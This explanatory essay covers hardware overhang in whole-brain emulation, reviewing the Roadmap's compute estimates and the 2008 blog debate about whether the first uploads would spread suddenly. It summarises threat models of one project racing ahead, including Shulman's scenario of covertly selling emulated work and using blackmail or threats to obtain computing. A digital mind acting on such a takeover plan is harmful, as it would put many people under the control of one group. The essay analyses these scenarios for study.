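# Hardware overhang in whole-brain emulation: why a late breakthrough in scanning or modelling could produce many fast uploads at once

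## What a brain emulation is and what it needs

Whole-brain emulation is a proposed technology for running a particular brain as a computer program. Researchers would record the brain's structure in very fine detail, turn the recording into software, and run the software on a computer, where it should think and act much as the original brain did. The result is called an emulation or upload. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain, or even a mouse brain. Work has gone furthest with very small animals. In 2026 the startup Eon Systems connected a model of a fruit fly's brain, with more than 125,000 neurons, to a simulated body, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons.

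Most later discussion starts from Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a technical report that grew out of a 2007 Oxford workshop and is usually called the Roadmap, after its subtitle. In the report, a simulation reproduces a system's outward behaviour, while an emulation reproduces the causal processes inside the system, at some chosen level of detail, and the behaviour follows from them. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model can write new entries in the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood event missing from the diary, it will probably make one up, because a diary holds far less information than the brain that produced it. An emulation of the diarist would either have the memory or report that it was absent.

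### Running a brain without understanding it

The word "emulation" comes from computing. Suppose a company relies on an old program that runs only on a machine nobody makes any more. Its engineers could study the program, guess how it works and write a replacement. Or they could write an emulator, a program that makes a new computer behave like the old one, and run the old program on it unchanged. To write the emulator, they need to know what the old machine did with each instruction, but not how the program works.

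Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, applies this comparison to brains in Horgan's interview *When Simulations Replace Reality*. An engineer who knew how each type of brain cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones could rebuild a brain from its parts, without a theory of how those parts produce a sense of humour or a gift for chess. Hanson had made the same point much earlier in *If Uploads Come First* (1994), where he likened uploading to porting, which means moving software to a new platform. One can port a program without understanding it, he wrote, as long as one understands the language it was written in.

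Emulating a brain is harder than emulating an old computer, because the computer's designers documented how it works and no one has such documentation for a neuron. The brain's machine and program also aren't separate, since learning changes the connections themselves. Sandberg and Bostrom say an emulation requires a database of all the necessary low-level facts about the brain, along with the local rules that determine how its state changes from one moment to the next. They concede that researchers would still need some understanding of higher functions to decide which data to collect and to tell whether the finished emulation works.

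Whole-brain emulation also depends on scale separation, which means that details below some level don't affect the behaviour being modelled. An emulation of a computer can ignore the voltages in its circuits because only the ones and zeros affect the result. In a turbulent fluid, small eddies alter large ones, so a model that leaves out the small ones goes wrong. Brains may have a level below which the details stop mattering, but only experiments can settle whether they do. If they don't, whole-brain emulation is infeasible.

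Sandberg and Bostrom also define levels of success, from a list of the brain's parts to an emulation that resembles one person's brain more than anyone else's. Above that they place an emulation that can fill a social role, for example by doing every task of an ordinary human job. This level matters most for the economic consequences. They leave aside the separate questions of whether the emulation is conscious and whether it is the same person as the original. The answers may matter a great deal morally, but an emulation that could do the work would be worth copying either way.

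### Scanning, modelling and computing

Scanning means recording a brain's cells, their connections and the relevant chemistry in enough detail to build an emulation. This includes a connectome, a complete map of the connections between the neurons of a brain or a piece of it. The thinnest nerve fibres are 50 nanometres across or less, and the consensus at the Oxford workshop was that a scan would need a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. The shapes and connections of the cells are probably not enough on their own. Electron microscopes, which have produced nearly all existing connectomes, show where two neurons meet but reveal very little about the transmitters and receptors at the junction, which help determine how strongly one cell affects the other. A newer method, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue until light microscopes can resolve the junctions, and it preserves chemical labels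 that electron microscopy cannot capture.

Modelling means turning the scan into a program that behaves as the brain did. A scan records the brain at one moment, so the model has to add how each kind of cell responds to its inputs within milliseconds, and how cells and connections change over hours and years as the person learns. Biophysicists have understood the fast responses for decades, according to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, while the slow changes depend on molecular machinery that existing models mostly leave out. An emulation that modelled only the fast responses might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not form new memories.

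Researchers have to record and stimulate living neurons to find the rules, so Zanichelli and colleagues treat recording brain activity as a separate capability, alongside mapping the brain's structure and running the emulation in a body. Recording belongs to modelling when the requirements are divided into scanning, modelling and computing. Sandberg's *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014) calls the same requirement "neuroscience".

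An emulation needs a computer with enough memory to hold the state of every part of the model, enough processing power to keep updating it, and fast enough links between processors to pass the signals. Processing power is usually measured in arithmetic operations per second (FLOP/s). An emulation runs in real time when it thinks as fast as the living brain. It also needs a body and surroundings, whether simulated or robotic, because people cut off from sensation and movement start to lose mental abilities within days. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a convincing environment for all the senses would take several hundred trillion FLOP/s, a tiny fraction of what they expect the brain itself to need.

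### Levels of detail

The processing and storage needed to emulate the brain itself depend on the level of detail. Sandberg and Bostrom use a scale of eleven levels, adapted from one that John Fiala proposed at the workshop. The scale runs from broad mental functions at level 1 to quantum interactions at level 11. They give both processing and storage figures for levels 3 to 10, all for emulating one human brain in real time.

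| Level | What the program represents | Processing (FLOP/s) | Storage (terabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 50 |
| 4 | Individual neurons that fire | 10^18 | 8,000 |
| 5 | Electrical state of small segments of each neuron | 10^22 | 10,000 |
| 6 | The above, plus concentrations of small molecules | 10^25 | 1 million |
| 7 | The above, plus proteins and gene expression | 10^26 | 10 million |
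| 8 | The above, plus the states of protein complexes | 10^27 | 100 million |
| 9 | The above, plus where the complexes sit in the cell | 10^30 | 1 billion |
| 10 | Single molecules | 10^43 | 3.1 × 10^14 |

Each processing figure is the number of items the program tracks, times the operations needed to update one item, times the updates per second. At level 5 the program tracks 10^15 segments of neurons, performs 1,000 operations on each per step, and takes 10,000 steps per second, which gives 10^22. The inputs for level 4 (10^15 connections, 10 operations, 1,000 steps) multiply to 10^19, ten times the printed figure. With the 2026 memo's lower count of 170 trillion connections, the product is 1.7 × 10^18. Sandberg and Bostrom call their estimates rough and debatable, so conclusions should not depend on a single factor of ten.

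Writers cite the Roadmap's range sometimes as 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s and sometimes as 10^18 to 10^25. Both ranges come from the same set of estimates, but the wide one covers levels 3 to 9 and the narrow one only levels 4 to 6, where an informal poll at the workshop placed the likely requirement. Two participants were more optimistic, and two suspected that at least the earliest emulations would need elements of levels 8 or 9.

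Even the narrow range spans a factor of ten million, and little has happened since to shrink it. Zanichelli and colleagues still describe which biological details are necessary as a central unresolved question. Schons (2025), in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, proposes a working minimum that includes neurons divided into segments, interacting chemical signalling systems, and connections that grow and disappear. This is close to level 5, plus processes that unfold over much longer periods.

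Storage requirements rise much more slowly than processing requirements at the levels that matter most. Between levels 4 and 5, processing grows ten-thousandfold and storage by a quarter. Sandberg therefore left storage out of his 2014 calculations, assuming there would be enough of it long before processors were fast enough. Zanichelli and colleagues, however, think memory and the links between processors limit present machines more than arithmetic speed does.

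### More copies or faster ones

A working emulation consists of a program and data describing the brain's current state. Its owners can save that data as a file, send it over a network and load it on another machine. At level 4 the file would hold 8,000 terabytes, and a link carrying one terabyte per second would transfer it in a little over two hours. The copy would have all the original's memories and skills, so it could start work without a childhood or training. The two would then diverge as they had different experiences. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, adds that owners could save an emulation at its most alert and start a fresh copy from that moment whenever a short task came up.

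Copying an emulation is easy, but each running copy occupies hardware. Spare computing power can go to more copies or to faster ones, because the processing an emulation needs rises in proportion to its speed. At the Roadmap's level 4 figure of 10^18 FLOP/s per emulation, a computing centre with 10^21 FLOP/s could run a thousand emulations in real time, or a hundred at ten times real time, each living through ten subjective days per calendar day. Grace (2015) points out in *Time flies when robots rule the earth* that an emulation at double speed needs about twice the processing but about the same memory. The thousand real-time emulations would therefore need 8 million terabytes of memory, and the hundred fast ones 800,000.

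Speeding up an emulation runs into limits that copying it does not. A nerve signal takes about a millisecond to cross the brain, so Sandberg and Bostrom calculate that the processors of a real-time emulation must be within 300 kilometres of each other, even if messages travel at the speed of light. At a thousand times real time, the limit is 300 metres. Slow links between chips limit speed much sooner. Schons reports that they made a basic human-scale model on about 14,000 graphics processors run 120 times slower than real time. Very fast emulations might also be poor value at first. Hanson expects them to learn quickly from books, but people learn most of a job from co-workers, and early on those co-workers would still work at human speed.

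### Destructive scanning and templates

With the methods now in sight, any scan detailed enough for an emulation would destroy the brain. Technicians fix the tissue chemically, take out the brain, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and image every slice. Methods that leave a living brain intact cannot capture enough detail throughout it. Functional MRI resolves about 100 micrometres, thousands of times the width of the details that matter, and sharper optical methods reach only about a millimetre deep. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest scanning people immediately after death or working from frozen brains. They expect the emulation to keep what the person knew, except for memories of the period just before the scan, because some recent information exists only as ongoing brain activity.

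Scanning destroys the brain, which limits how many people will volunteer, but a single successful scan of one person, called a template, can supply any number of copies. In Horgan's interview, Hanson predicts that most emulations will descend from the few hundred people who turn out to be most productive. His 1994 example is a contract lawyer who is content to be copied as long as her copies can earn a tolerable living. If nobody stops her, she keeps making copies until lawyers' pay has fallen to the lowest level she accepts, and by then a large share of contract lawyers may be copies of her. Shulman describes the same process in terms of hardware, with owners adding copies until the rising price of computing equals the falling wage. Both accounts assume open competition and people willing to be copied on these terms. Hanson acknowledges that a workforce copied from one mind could do badly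 in work that benefits from varied thinking.

### Hardware overhang and the sharp transition

Hardware overhang is computing power that already exists, beyond what one emulation needs, when the first emulation works. The term comes from AI research, where AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines it as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems exists by the time anyone has written the software. Usage varies, and *Taboo "compute overhang"* advises people to avoid the term or define it each time. For emulation, Sandberg uses a measure he calls overshoot, the number of real-time emulations that one million dollars of computing can run when emulation first becomes possible. At an overshoot of 1,000, the hardware for each emulation would cost a thousand dollars. At an overshoot below 1, it would cost more than a million dollars, and Sandberg thinks emulations begin to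 compete with human workers at roughly one million. Recent estimates count the available hardware in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, an AI chip.

The size of the overhang depends on whether scanning, modelling or computing is ready last. A case is called scanning-limited, modelling-limited or hardware-limited accordingly. In a sharp transition, a phrase that dates back to Hanson's 1994 essay, the world goes from few or no emulations to economically important numbers of them within months, much faster than computing power grows.

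Since 2008, people have debated whether a late breakthrough in scanning or modelling would produce many fast emulations at once. Computers improve for commercial reasons unrelated to brains, so they may be able to run many emulations well before anyone can make one. The first working emulation could then be copied many times almost at once, and some of the copies could think much faster than any human. If sufficient computing power came last instead, the first emulations would be few, expensive and probably slow.

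## 2008: how fast the first emulations would spread

In November 2008, Robin Hanson debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, who researches the dangers of advanced AI, on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. They disagreed about whether one AI project could improve its system so quickly that it left the rest of the world behind, a scenario they called "foom". Hanson used emulations as his test case because he understood them better than other kinds of AI. Carl Shulman and the economist James Miller replied with their own scenarios. All four assumed for the sake of argument that someone would build a working emulation, and they debated what would happen in the following months and years.

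### A race among many teams

Hanson's *Emulations Go Foom* (2008) starts with the incentives to invest. An emulation is of little direct use if, adjusted for its speed, it costs more to run than a human wage. Exclusive rights to one that costs less than most wages would be worth many trillions of dollars, and society would gain even more, so it might make sense for society to spend a trillion dollars on a 1% chance of success. Hanson doubts that anyone would, because the winner would keep only a small part of the gain and people with that much money hear too many clever people make crazy claims. He expects dozens of groups to try once a 1% chance costs less than a billion dollars. If fifty groups each had an independent 1% chance, the chance of at least one success would be about 40%.

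Most of these groups fail within ten years, since few investors tolerate a decade of losses. Each team first aims for as much fidelity as it can afford, because it wants an emulation it can talk to. Eventually one team has an emulation that is clearly sane and cooperative. Hanson thinks its lead could hardly be much more than a year, because he can't imagine many different ways of emulating a brain, and news of even a very expensive success would bring enormous investment into the race.

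The leading team then has to make its emulation cheaper. Its engineers try many shortcuts, checking each time that the emulation is still sane. Hanson expects them to cut the cost by several orders of magnitude easily, after which further savings get hard to find. A few insights would help a lot, but most of the gain would come from many small improvements.

Sales begin when an emulation costs much less than the wages of some profession with members available to scan. Even then, Hanson expects months or years to pass while regulators decide whether to approve the product, sellers learn how to market it, and customers rearrange their work around it. The first team to emulate a brain may not be the first to sell emulations, and the first to sell them may not be the first to make them very cheap. He still expects emulations and their owners to dominate the world economy before long, and the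 economy to settle into a faster rate of growth, as it did after farming and industry. But he denies that one team would get far enough ahead to take over. He thinks a leading country might, at most, dominate the world as much as Britain did after the Industrial Revolution.

A long regulatory delay could make the change more sudden when it came, because computers keep getting cheaper and engineers keep finding shortcuts while regulators deliberate. If the price of computing halves every two years, a four-year wait for approval means that each dollar buys four times as many emulations on the first day of sales.

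### Cutting costs after the first success

In the comments, Yudkowsky disputed that emulations could easily be made much cheaper to run. He wrote that copying a whole bird is a much weaker claim than making the copy several orders of magnitude more efficient without understanding how it works. He also thought that anyone who could make an emulation a thousand times cheaper without driving it insane could make it smarter too. If so, Hanson's economy of cheaper, faster, but otherwise ordinary human minds would not last long.

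Hanson replied that he was measuring savings relative to a first emulation that would probably include far more detail than it needed, and that the Roadmap agreed with him. This answers much of the objection. A team that had modelled every protein complex in a neuron could try a version that tracked only voltages and a few chemicals, feed both the same inputs and compare the results. The team would need a good test but no theory of thought, and it would learn little about how to make anyone cleverer. Yudkowsky's inference is stronger for savings beyond that point, because engineers who replace a whole circuit with a simpler program have to know what the circuit does.

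Dropping detail could greatly reduce the processing needed, since the Roadmap's processing figures for levels 4 and 6 differ by a factor of ten million. The two workshop participants who suspected that the earliest emulations would need elements of level 8 or 9 thought that mature ones could run mostly at level 4 or 5. But emulations may need more detail than that. Zanichelli and colleagues say that a highly detailed model might need hundreds of segments per neuron, or something more complex still. If the first working emulation were already close to the minimum detail needed, its makers would have little to cut.

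Savings of this size would be a second source of sudden growth, separate from any hardware overhang. Suppose computing is the last technology to be ready, so the largest machine available can only just run the first emulation. With hardware progress alone, the number of emulations per dollar would double each time the price of computing halved. A thousandfold saving equals about ten halvings, or twenty years of progress at one halving every two years. If engineers found it within two years of the first success, the same machine could then run a thousand emulations instead of one.

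The savings would probably be smaller if computing were scarce, though. Hanson's teams use as much fidelity as their resources allow, so a team short of computing would include little needless detail. It would also have spent the previous years looking for shortcuts, with animal brains to practise on. Teams with plenty of computing can include more needless detail, which they can cut later. The largest savings are therefore likely where there is already a hardware overhang, and would add to it.

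Testing also takes time. Yudkowsky worried about emulated people who seem fine at first and slowly go insane. To catch a fault that appears after a subjective year, a team has to run the emulation for that long, which takes about five weeks at ten times real time and ten years at a tenth of real time. Copying lets a team test many shortcuts at once but does not shorten any one trial. The ethics of these trials are also disputed. Yudkowsky said that Hanson was describing torture and murder without mentioning it, while Hanson saw nothing obviously unethical in experimenting on a willing emulated volunteer, or on oneself. A government that sided with Yudkowsky could stop the trials and so prevent most of the savings from shortcuts.

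### Emulated engineers

Shulman thought Hanson had missed the most important use of cheap emulations. In *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* (2008), he imagines a billion-dollar project employing thousands of engineers of widely varying ability. Once an emulation costs less to run than it can earn, the project gains more from running copies of its best engineers than from hiring more people. An emulated engineer can study an unfamiliar field at high speed, and the project can then make many copies of the newly trained version. After that, the supply of computers, rather than of experts, limits progress.

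He describes this with three quantities. The stock of knowledge, s, is the number of researcher-years that people and emulations have spent on improving emulation. The hardware base, h, is the amount of computing the project has. The efficiency, e, is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. The number at work is then h times e, and since each of them adds one researcher-year per year,

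ds/dt = h·e(s)

Shulman treats h as fixed in the short run, while e depends on s, because research reduces the computing power each emulation needs. This creates a feedback loop in which more research allows more researchers to run on the same computers. He says that steady doubling would require e to be a very specific function of s, which would differ for each value of h. If e rises much more slowly than that, progress becomes very slow. If the project gets ten times the hardware, he expects an immediate explosion of improvement.

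He did not choose a formula for e, and a reader asked under the post for someone to explain the point with equations. The power law e = c·s^β, which is an illustration added here and not part of Shulman's post, makes the argument easier to check. The constant c sets the level of efficiency, and β is the number of times efficiency doubles when the total stock of research doubles. For any β other than 1, the solution is

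s^(1−β) = s₀^(1−β) + (1−β)·h·c·t

where s₀ is the stock of research when the emulated engineers start work and t is the time since then.

When β is below 1, research never stops, but each doubling takes longer than the last. With β = 1/2, for example, the project gains the same number of emulated researchers every year, which is a shrinking percentage of its workforce.

When β equals 1, the solution is s = s₀·exp(h·c·t), so the stock of research doubles every 0.69/(h·c) years, which is Shulman's steady doubling. With ten times the hardware, each doubling takes a tenth as long. To keep the original pace on the larger machine, c would have to be ten times smaller, which is why Shulman says that each value of h needs its own function.

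When β is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. No real project could do that, because an emulation needs a minimum amount of computing to run its necessary details, so the savings eventually run out. Until then, progress would keep speeding up.

To see how much the hardware matters, suppose that 5,000 people worked for ten years to produce the first emulation cheap enough to replace them, so s₀ is 50,000 researcher-years. The table shows how long the emulated workforce would then take to make emulations ten times cheaper.

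| Emulated researchers at the start | β = 1/2 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 180 years | 23 years | 7 years |
| 50,000 | 18 years | 2.3 years | 8 months |
| 5 million | 66 days | 8 days | 2.5 days |

The next tenfold saving would take ten times as long as the previous one if β = 1/2, the same time if β = 1, and about a third as long if β = 2.

In this version of the model, hardware determines how fast the process runs, and β determines whether it speeds up or slows down. Shulman's claim that a large enough hardware base causes an explosion is therefore too strong, because extra computers can't raise β above 1. But a project with a large overhang might not need an explosion. Even with β = 1/2, five million emulated engineers would make emulations ten times cheaper in about two months. The next tenfold reduction would take nearly two years, but by then the project would be far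 ahead of a rival that was still hiring people.

The bottom row is certainly too fast, because the formula treats five million researchers as a thousand times more productive than five thousand. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of the research group Epoch AI examine the same kind of feedback in AI research, using a quantity r that corresponds to β here. When they measure research effort by the number of published papers, their central estimates of r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models are above 1, but the uncertainty includes values below 1.

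They then account for AI research also needing computers for experiments. They estimate that about two thirds of a leading company's research spending goes on computing. If the number of researchers grows but the computing for experiments does not, they calculate that the effective value of r falls to about a third, which puts all their estimates below 1. They add that even an unlimited number of excellent researchers would have to wait for experiments to finish, and would have to make some discoveries in sequence.

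Both problems would affect an emulation project, perhaps more severely. Its experiments would be trial runs of emulations on the same machines that its emulated engineers need, and some trials would have to last for months of subjective time. Shulman's feedback would still speed up the work, but gains that the simple formula predicts within days would probably take months or years.

### Where the hardware would come from

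Shulman's argument requires the project to get a lot of hardware soon after the first success. He thinks the easiest source is a government, which could give it a large fraction of the country's server farms. Because an emulation at this stage costs less than a well-paid employee, he concludes that the project could immediately run many millions of copies in real time.

That conclusion depends on how much computing the country already owns, as well as on the cost of one copy. At $50,000 a year each, two million copies would need $100 billion of computing a year. The country might not own that much if computing had been the last of the required technologies to arrive. Shulman therefore assumes a hardware overhang, although he doesn't say so.

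A company without government backing would need another way to get computing power. Shulman suggests that fast emulations could write books, music and computer games to sell through an existing company's website, without revealing who made them. The project could spend the income on more computing, and as labour costs fell, more products would become profitable. Its leaders could also secretly ask a few dozen billionaires and chief executives for time on their server farms. To prove that the emulation worked, they could run it at a thousand times human speed and have it write a long, original text immediately on request. Shulman expects the leaders to use promises, blackmail or threats where necessary.

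Hanson called this argument a basic economic confusion. A company that sells emulations for more than they cost becomes rich, he wrote, but being rich doesn't make it better at finding further improvements, since everyone else with money can invest in research too. Yudkowsky answered that the leader would have the cheapest researchers, because it could get its emulations "wholesale instead of retail". Hanson replied that this ignored opportunity cost, the income a company gives up by using something itself instead of selling it.

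Suppose an emulated engineer costs $20,000 a year to run, and other companies would pay $100,000 a year to rent one. Hanson argued that using the engineer in-house costs the leader the $100,000 it could have earned in rent, which is no less than a rival pays for a human engineer. If buying from oneself were such an advantage, he added, companies would join together into large cooperatives, but conglomerates usually do better when they are broken up.

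Hanson's reply works once there is a market for renting out emulations, which by his own account would take months or years to develop. Until then the leader has few customers, so using its emulated engineers in-house costs it little more than the computing. Shulman gave another reason to wait before selling emulations. The company would probably lose control of its methods, because intellectual property isn't secure, and would then face competition in markets it could have had to itself.

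Miller also argued that the leader's higher earnings would give it no financial advantage if investors expected a rival with a worse emulation to become profitable in the long run, because the rival could then raise all the money it wanted. Shulman accepted this only where lenders could trust that the rival would repay them and that the government wouldn't seize the company. Even with enough money, the rival would have to compete for a small number of human experts until it had a cheap emulation of its own, while the leader could copy its emulated experts.

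### A slow first emulation and years of warning

Miller's *Billion Dollar Bots* (2008) gives the clearest picture of a gradual arrival. Because hardware can partly make up for poor software, he argues, the first emulation might run on computers worth billions of dollars. A company or a rich individual might fund it even at a large loss, since the first people to emulate a brain would be famous forever.

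He imagines a group with $300 million that goes ahead as soon as that sum is enough. Renting is better than buying, because a group that needs only a thousand hours of computing to prove its success can rent machines worth roughly $3 billion at off-peak times. Even on those machines, the emulation might run at a tenth of human speed, so a thousand hours would give it a hundred subjective hours, or about four days. That would be enough to demonstrate the emulation but not to get much work out of it.

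Miller expects that, because computers were getting steadily cheaper, everyone would realise cheap emulations were coming years before they arrived. His figures allow a rough estimate of how many years. Real-time operation would take about $30 billion of hardware, and Sandberg expects emulations to start competing with human workers at about $1 million. The price of computing would have to fall by a factor of 30,000, or about fifteen halvings, which would take thirty years at one halving every two years. If engineers also cut the computing an emulation needs by a factor of a thousand, five halvings would remain, or about ten years.

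Hanson expects the warning to draw in private investors in the meantime, while Miller expects governments to spend trillions on national projects. Miller fears that the United States and China would be caught in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by taking risks whatever the other does, although both would prefer that both go slowly. His one hope is an American lead so large that China wouldn't try to compete, which he thinks is unlikely given China's rapid growth.

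Hardware spending on this scale would not by itself make emulations arrive suddenly. At $30 billion per real-time emulation, a trillion dollars would buy enough hardware for about 33. If shortcuts made each emulation a thousand times cheaper, the same trillion would run about 33,000, so governments in Miller's race would have good reason to fund research into them. His long warning also depends on computing being the last technology to arrive. With a large overhang, $300 million might pay for thousands of copies on the first day.

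### Leaks, expropriation and the first useful copies

Hanson's case for a small lead depends on innovations leaking to rivals. He thinks that life got so far ahead of nonliving matter, and humans so far ahead of other animals, because useful innovations could hardly cross from one group to the other. Farmers and industrialists had much smaller leads because their neighbours could copy them. Shulman replied that companies often keep technical secrets for at least a few months. He thought the Manhattan Project failed to keep its secrets from the Soviet Union because many of its scientists sympathised with Communism, and that it kept them better from the Nazis. He also thought that a project could choose loyal people to scan and that their copies would cooperate closely. Hanson doubted this, and said that a project that cared about profit would choose people for their sanity and earning power.

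The two positions are closer than they look, because Hanson allows the leader up to about a year. What the leader could do in that time depends on hardware. With β = 1/2 and five thousand emulated engineers, it could do little that its rivals couldn't match. With five million, it could make its emulations ten times cheaper with months to spare, unless testing delayed it.

They also disagreed about whether governments would take over the technology. Shulman thought that any American or Chinese president who understood it would nationalise the company that had it, since emulations would put nearly everyone out of work and upset the military balance. He compared leaving it in private hands to letting private citizens own nuclear missiles. Hanson answered that nuclear weapons are only good for war, while emulations would spread as other cheaper products do, because companies and countries profit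 from using them. In a later post, *Total Tech Wars*, he warned that talking about a technology as a war can bring the war about. If Shulman is right, a government could skip the approvals and marketing that slow companies down in Hanson's scenario, and give the project its computers at once. In Miller's scenario, governments have less to seize because they have been funding their own projects since the first expensive success.

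The remaining disagreement is whether the first copies would be useful immediately. Shulman's emulated engineers can start straight away, because they already know the job and don't need customers. Hanson's emulations make money mainly by selling their work, so they have to wait for the market. Miller's are too slow and expensive to be worth employing as engineers. Yudkowsky agreed that the first emulations would give their makers no special advantage if they ran at a hundredth of human speed. But he also imagined a team with a one-day lead whose computers, built with very advanced nanotechnology, ran its emulations ten thousand times faster than people think. That day would give the team's engineers 27 subjective years to work on improvements. Two days later, in *Total Tech Wars*, Hanson granted that one group could gain enormous wealth if it made the last breakthrough in modelling when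 computers were already cheap.

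## 2009–2010: why the last missing technology decides how sudden the arrival is

In 2009, IBM researchers announced the largest brain simulation yet run on a supercomputer. Their program, C2, simulated a billion neurons and 10 trillion connections, more of each than a cat's brain contains. The supercomputer, Dawn, drew 1.4 megawatts and took 500 seconds to simulate 5 seconds of activity. C2's network was inspired by biology but did not reproduce any particular cat's brain. DARPA, the US military's research agency, was also spending at least $40 million on a processor meant to match a mammalian brain in function, size and power consumption.

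Hanson thought this was big and bad news. In *Bad Emulation Advance*, a post on *Overcoming Bias*, he argued that people should care which of the three technologies is ready last and hope it is computing.

### Hanson's order of preference

If computing is the last technology to be ready, the first emulations are expensive, and they take over jobs slowly as their costs fall. Anyone can follow the price of computing and see roughly when the next profession will be affected. Many competing producers make computers, so Hanson worries less that one group would have emulations long before everybody else.

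He expects scanning to advance fairly gradually too, but it was a small industry, and a surprise investment could advance it a lot. There might be billions or even trillions of copies of the first person scanned. By the time a team had scanned a second person, or a hundredth, copies of the first few might already fill most jobs. The first team to make a scan could become very powerful unless it had already made agreements with other teams.

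Hanson seems most worried about modelling coming last. Progress in modelling is more random and harder to predict, so a burst of insight could start the transition when nobody expects it. He thinks this could produce large inequalities in economic and military power, both between the competing teams and for the ordinary people whose work emulations take over. DARPA's project seemed to be mainly about hardware, which made computing less likely to be last, so he complained that the agency was funding "exactly the wrong research".

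Whether he was right about DARPA depends on how much computing an emulation needs. A commenter on Overcoming Bias estimated that C2 was five orders of magnitude short of a real-time human emulation, and seven or eight if Henry Markram, who was building much more biologically detailed simulations, was right in his attack on IBM's announcement. If computing power doubles every two years, closing a gap of five orders of magnitude would take 33 years, and closing a gap of eight would take 53. With either gap, $40 million for a new chip would hardly have changed the order in which the technologies arrived.

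Another reader pointed out that Hanson had spent the previous year arguing against sudden, local takeovers and now seemed to fear one. Hanson answered that there are several kinds of locality. He said most of the future population could descend from one scanned person without any single group controlling it, because the copies could still compete.

Hanson's reasons mostly concern how each field makes progress and who has access to the results. He says little about the computing power that accumulates while a slower field catches up, although he had described this situation in 1994, when he imagined researchers learning to model brain cells only after human-level hardware existed.

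### The hardware argument for AI

The surplus of computers is central to a paper on AI from the following year. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, examined an argument that several well-known AI researchers had made. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Within a few decades, continued improvement in hardware will provide cheap processing power exceeding that of the human brain.
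2. Once such power is cheap, researchers will probably develop software with human-level abilities within about two decades.
3. Therefore there will probably be human-level AI before 2060.

One of those researchers, the roboticist Hans Moravec, argued in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) that the performance of AI programs tends to improve as fast as researchers get access to better machines. If so, human-level software should follow soon after human-level hardware.

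In a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Sandberg summarised the talk he and Shulman gave at a conference in Munich. His version of the argument allows thirty years for the software and adds a step in which human-level AI leads to an intelligence explosion, a period when AI systems rapidly improve AI. He uses "singularity" for the upheaval that would follow. He thinks the hardware premise is pretty plausible and the intelligence explosion moderately so. Critics usually attack the premise about software, because people can have a fast computer without knowing how to make it think.

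Shulman and Sandberg found only a weak link between better hardware and better AI in many fields. They suggest that AI depends on rare inventions that have to come one after another. For example, Sandberg says 10,000 people working on a problem for one year probably can't beat 1,000 people working on it for ten. Researchers also need the results of one experiment before they can design the next. If this is right, progress will be slow and intermittent, and perhaps unpredictable.

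Slow software development would also make the arrival of human-level AI more sudden. If software is easy, the first human-level AI appears almost as soon as anyone can afford the hardware. The project that builds it will be using about the largest machine it can get, with little capacity left for more copies, so any intelligence explosion can go only as fast as people add hardware. If software is hard, computers keep improving for years after they are powerful enough for human-level AI, and when the software works there is enough hardware to run many copies, or faster or larger versions, immediately.

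Sandberg concludes that people who are optimistic about software should expect an early and fairly gradual singularity, while pessimists should expect a late and very sharp one. He thinks a late but smooth singularity is hard to argue for coherently. If cheap hardware arrives on schedule, only software can cause a long delay, and that delay creates the hardware surplus. Salamon (2011) similarly argues that if software is the bottleneck, by the time someone designs it there may be enough hardware to run an AI far faster than a human thinks.

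### From AI to emulation

At the end of the post, Sandberg extends the argument to emulations. He has concluded that a late breakthrough in AI would be dangerous, so he considers whether an earlier transition through brain emulation might be safer, since computing might be the last requirement to be met. But he notes that neuroscience could delay emulation just as software delays AI. Computers would keep getting cheaper in the meantime, creating the same overhang.

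For emulation, the argument can be restated in six steps:

1. An emulation requires an adequate scan, an adequate model and enough computing power. Two of the three without the other produce nothing useful.
2. Computing gets cheaper because of demand from other industries, whether or not anyone is making progress on brains.
3. At some date, the computing needed to run one emulation in real time becomes affordable, but the scan or the model is still missing.
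4. The missing technology arrives some years later.
5. The first working emulation can then be copied at little cost, and the copies can run on computers that already exist.
6. Therefore the world goes from no emulations to very many within months, much faster than computing power grows.

A difference between emulation and AI weakens one of Sandberg's conclusions. In this argument, a breakthrough is late if it comes after the hardware is ready, and nobody knows when the hardware for emulation will be ready, because nobody knows how detailed an emulation must be. Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) reports the Roadmap's estimate that a million dollars would buy 10^18 FLOP/s around 2019 and 10^25 FLOP/s around 2044. Those dates imply that computing per dollar doubles about every 13 months. If it doubled every two and a half years instead, the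 second date would move to about 2077.

Suppose the first scan and model good enough for an emulation were ready in 2060. If emulations needed 10^18 FLOP/s, affordable computers fast enough to run them would have existed for about forty years, and the arrival would be very sudden. If they needed 10^25, such computers would still be 17 years away, so the first emulations would spread gradually even though they arrived late. Sandberg, who co-wrote the Roadmap, seems to have accepted something like this in the comments on Hanson's post. He wrote that if emulations need detail at the level of molecules, they will be extremely expensive to run and will arrive late this century, if ever.

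### How much warning each case would give

People would have the most warning if computing power were the last technology to arrive. Forecasters have a long record of computing prices and several estimates of the power needed, so they can give a range of dates, though a wide one. The first successful emulation would narrow that range by showing how much computing was enough. If that emulation cost as much as Miller's, people would then have years or decades to prepare for cheap ones.

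If scanning came last, the warning would be shorter and would start when somebody funded a large programme. The Roadmap author who commented on Hanson's post compared developing the scanning technology to the Human Genome Project and guessed that it would take about a decade, but said the timing depended on when people started "throwing money on it". A project of that size would be hard to hide. By then, though, the computers would be cheap and the models ready, so emulations would arrive suddenly once the first adequate scan was finished.

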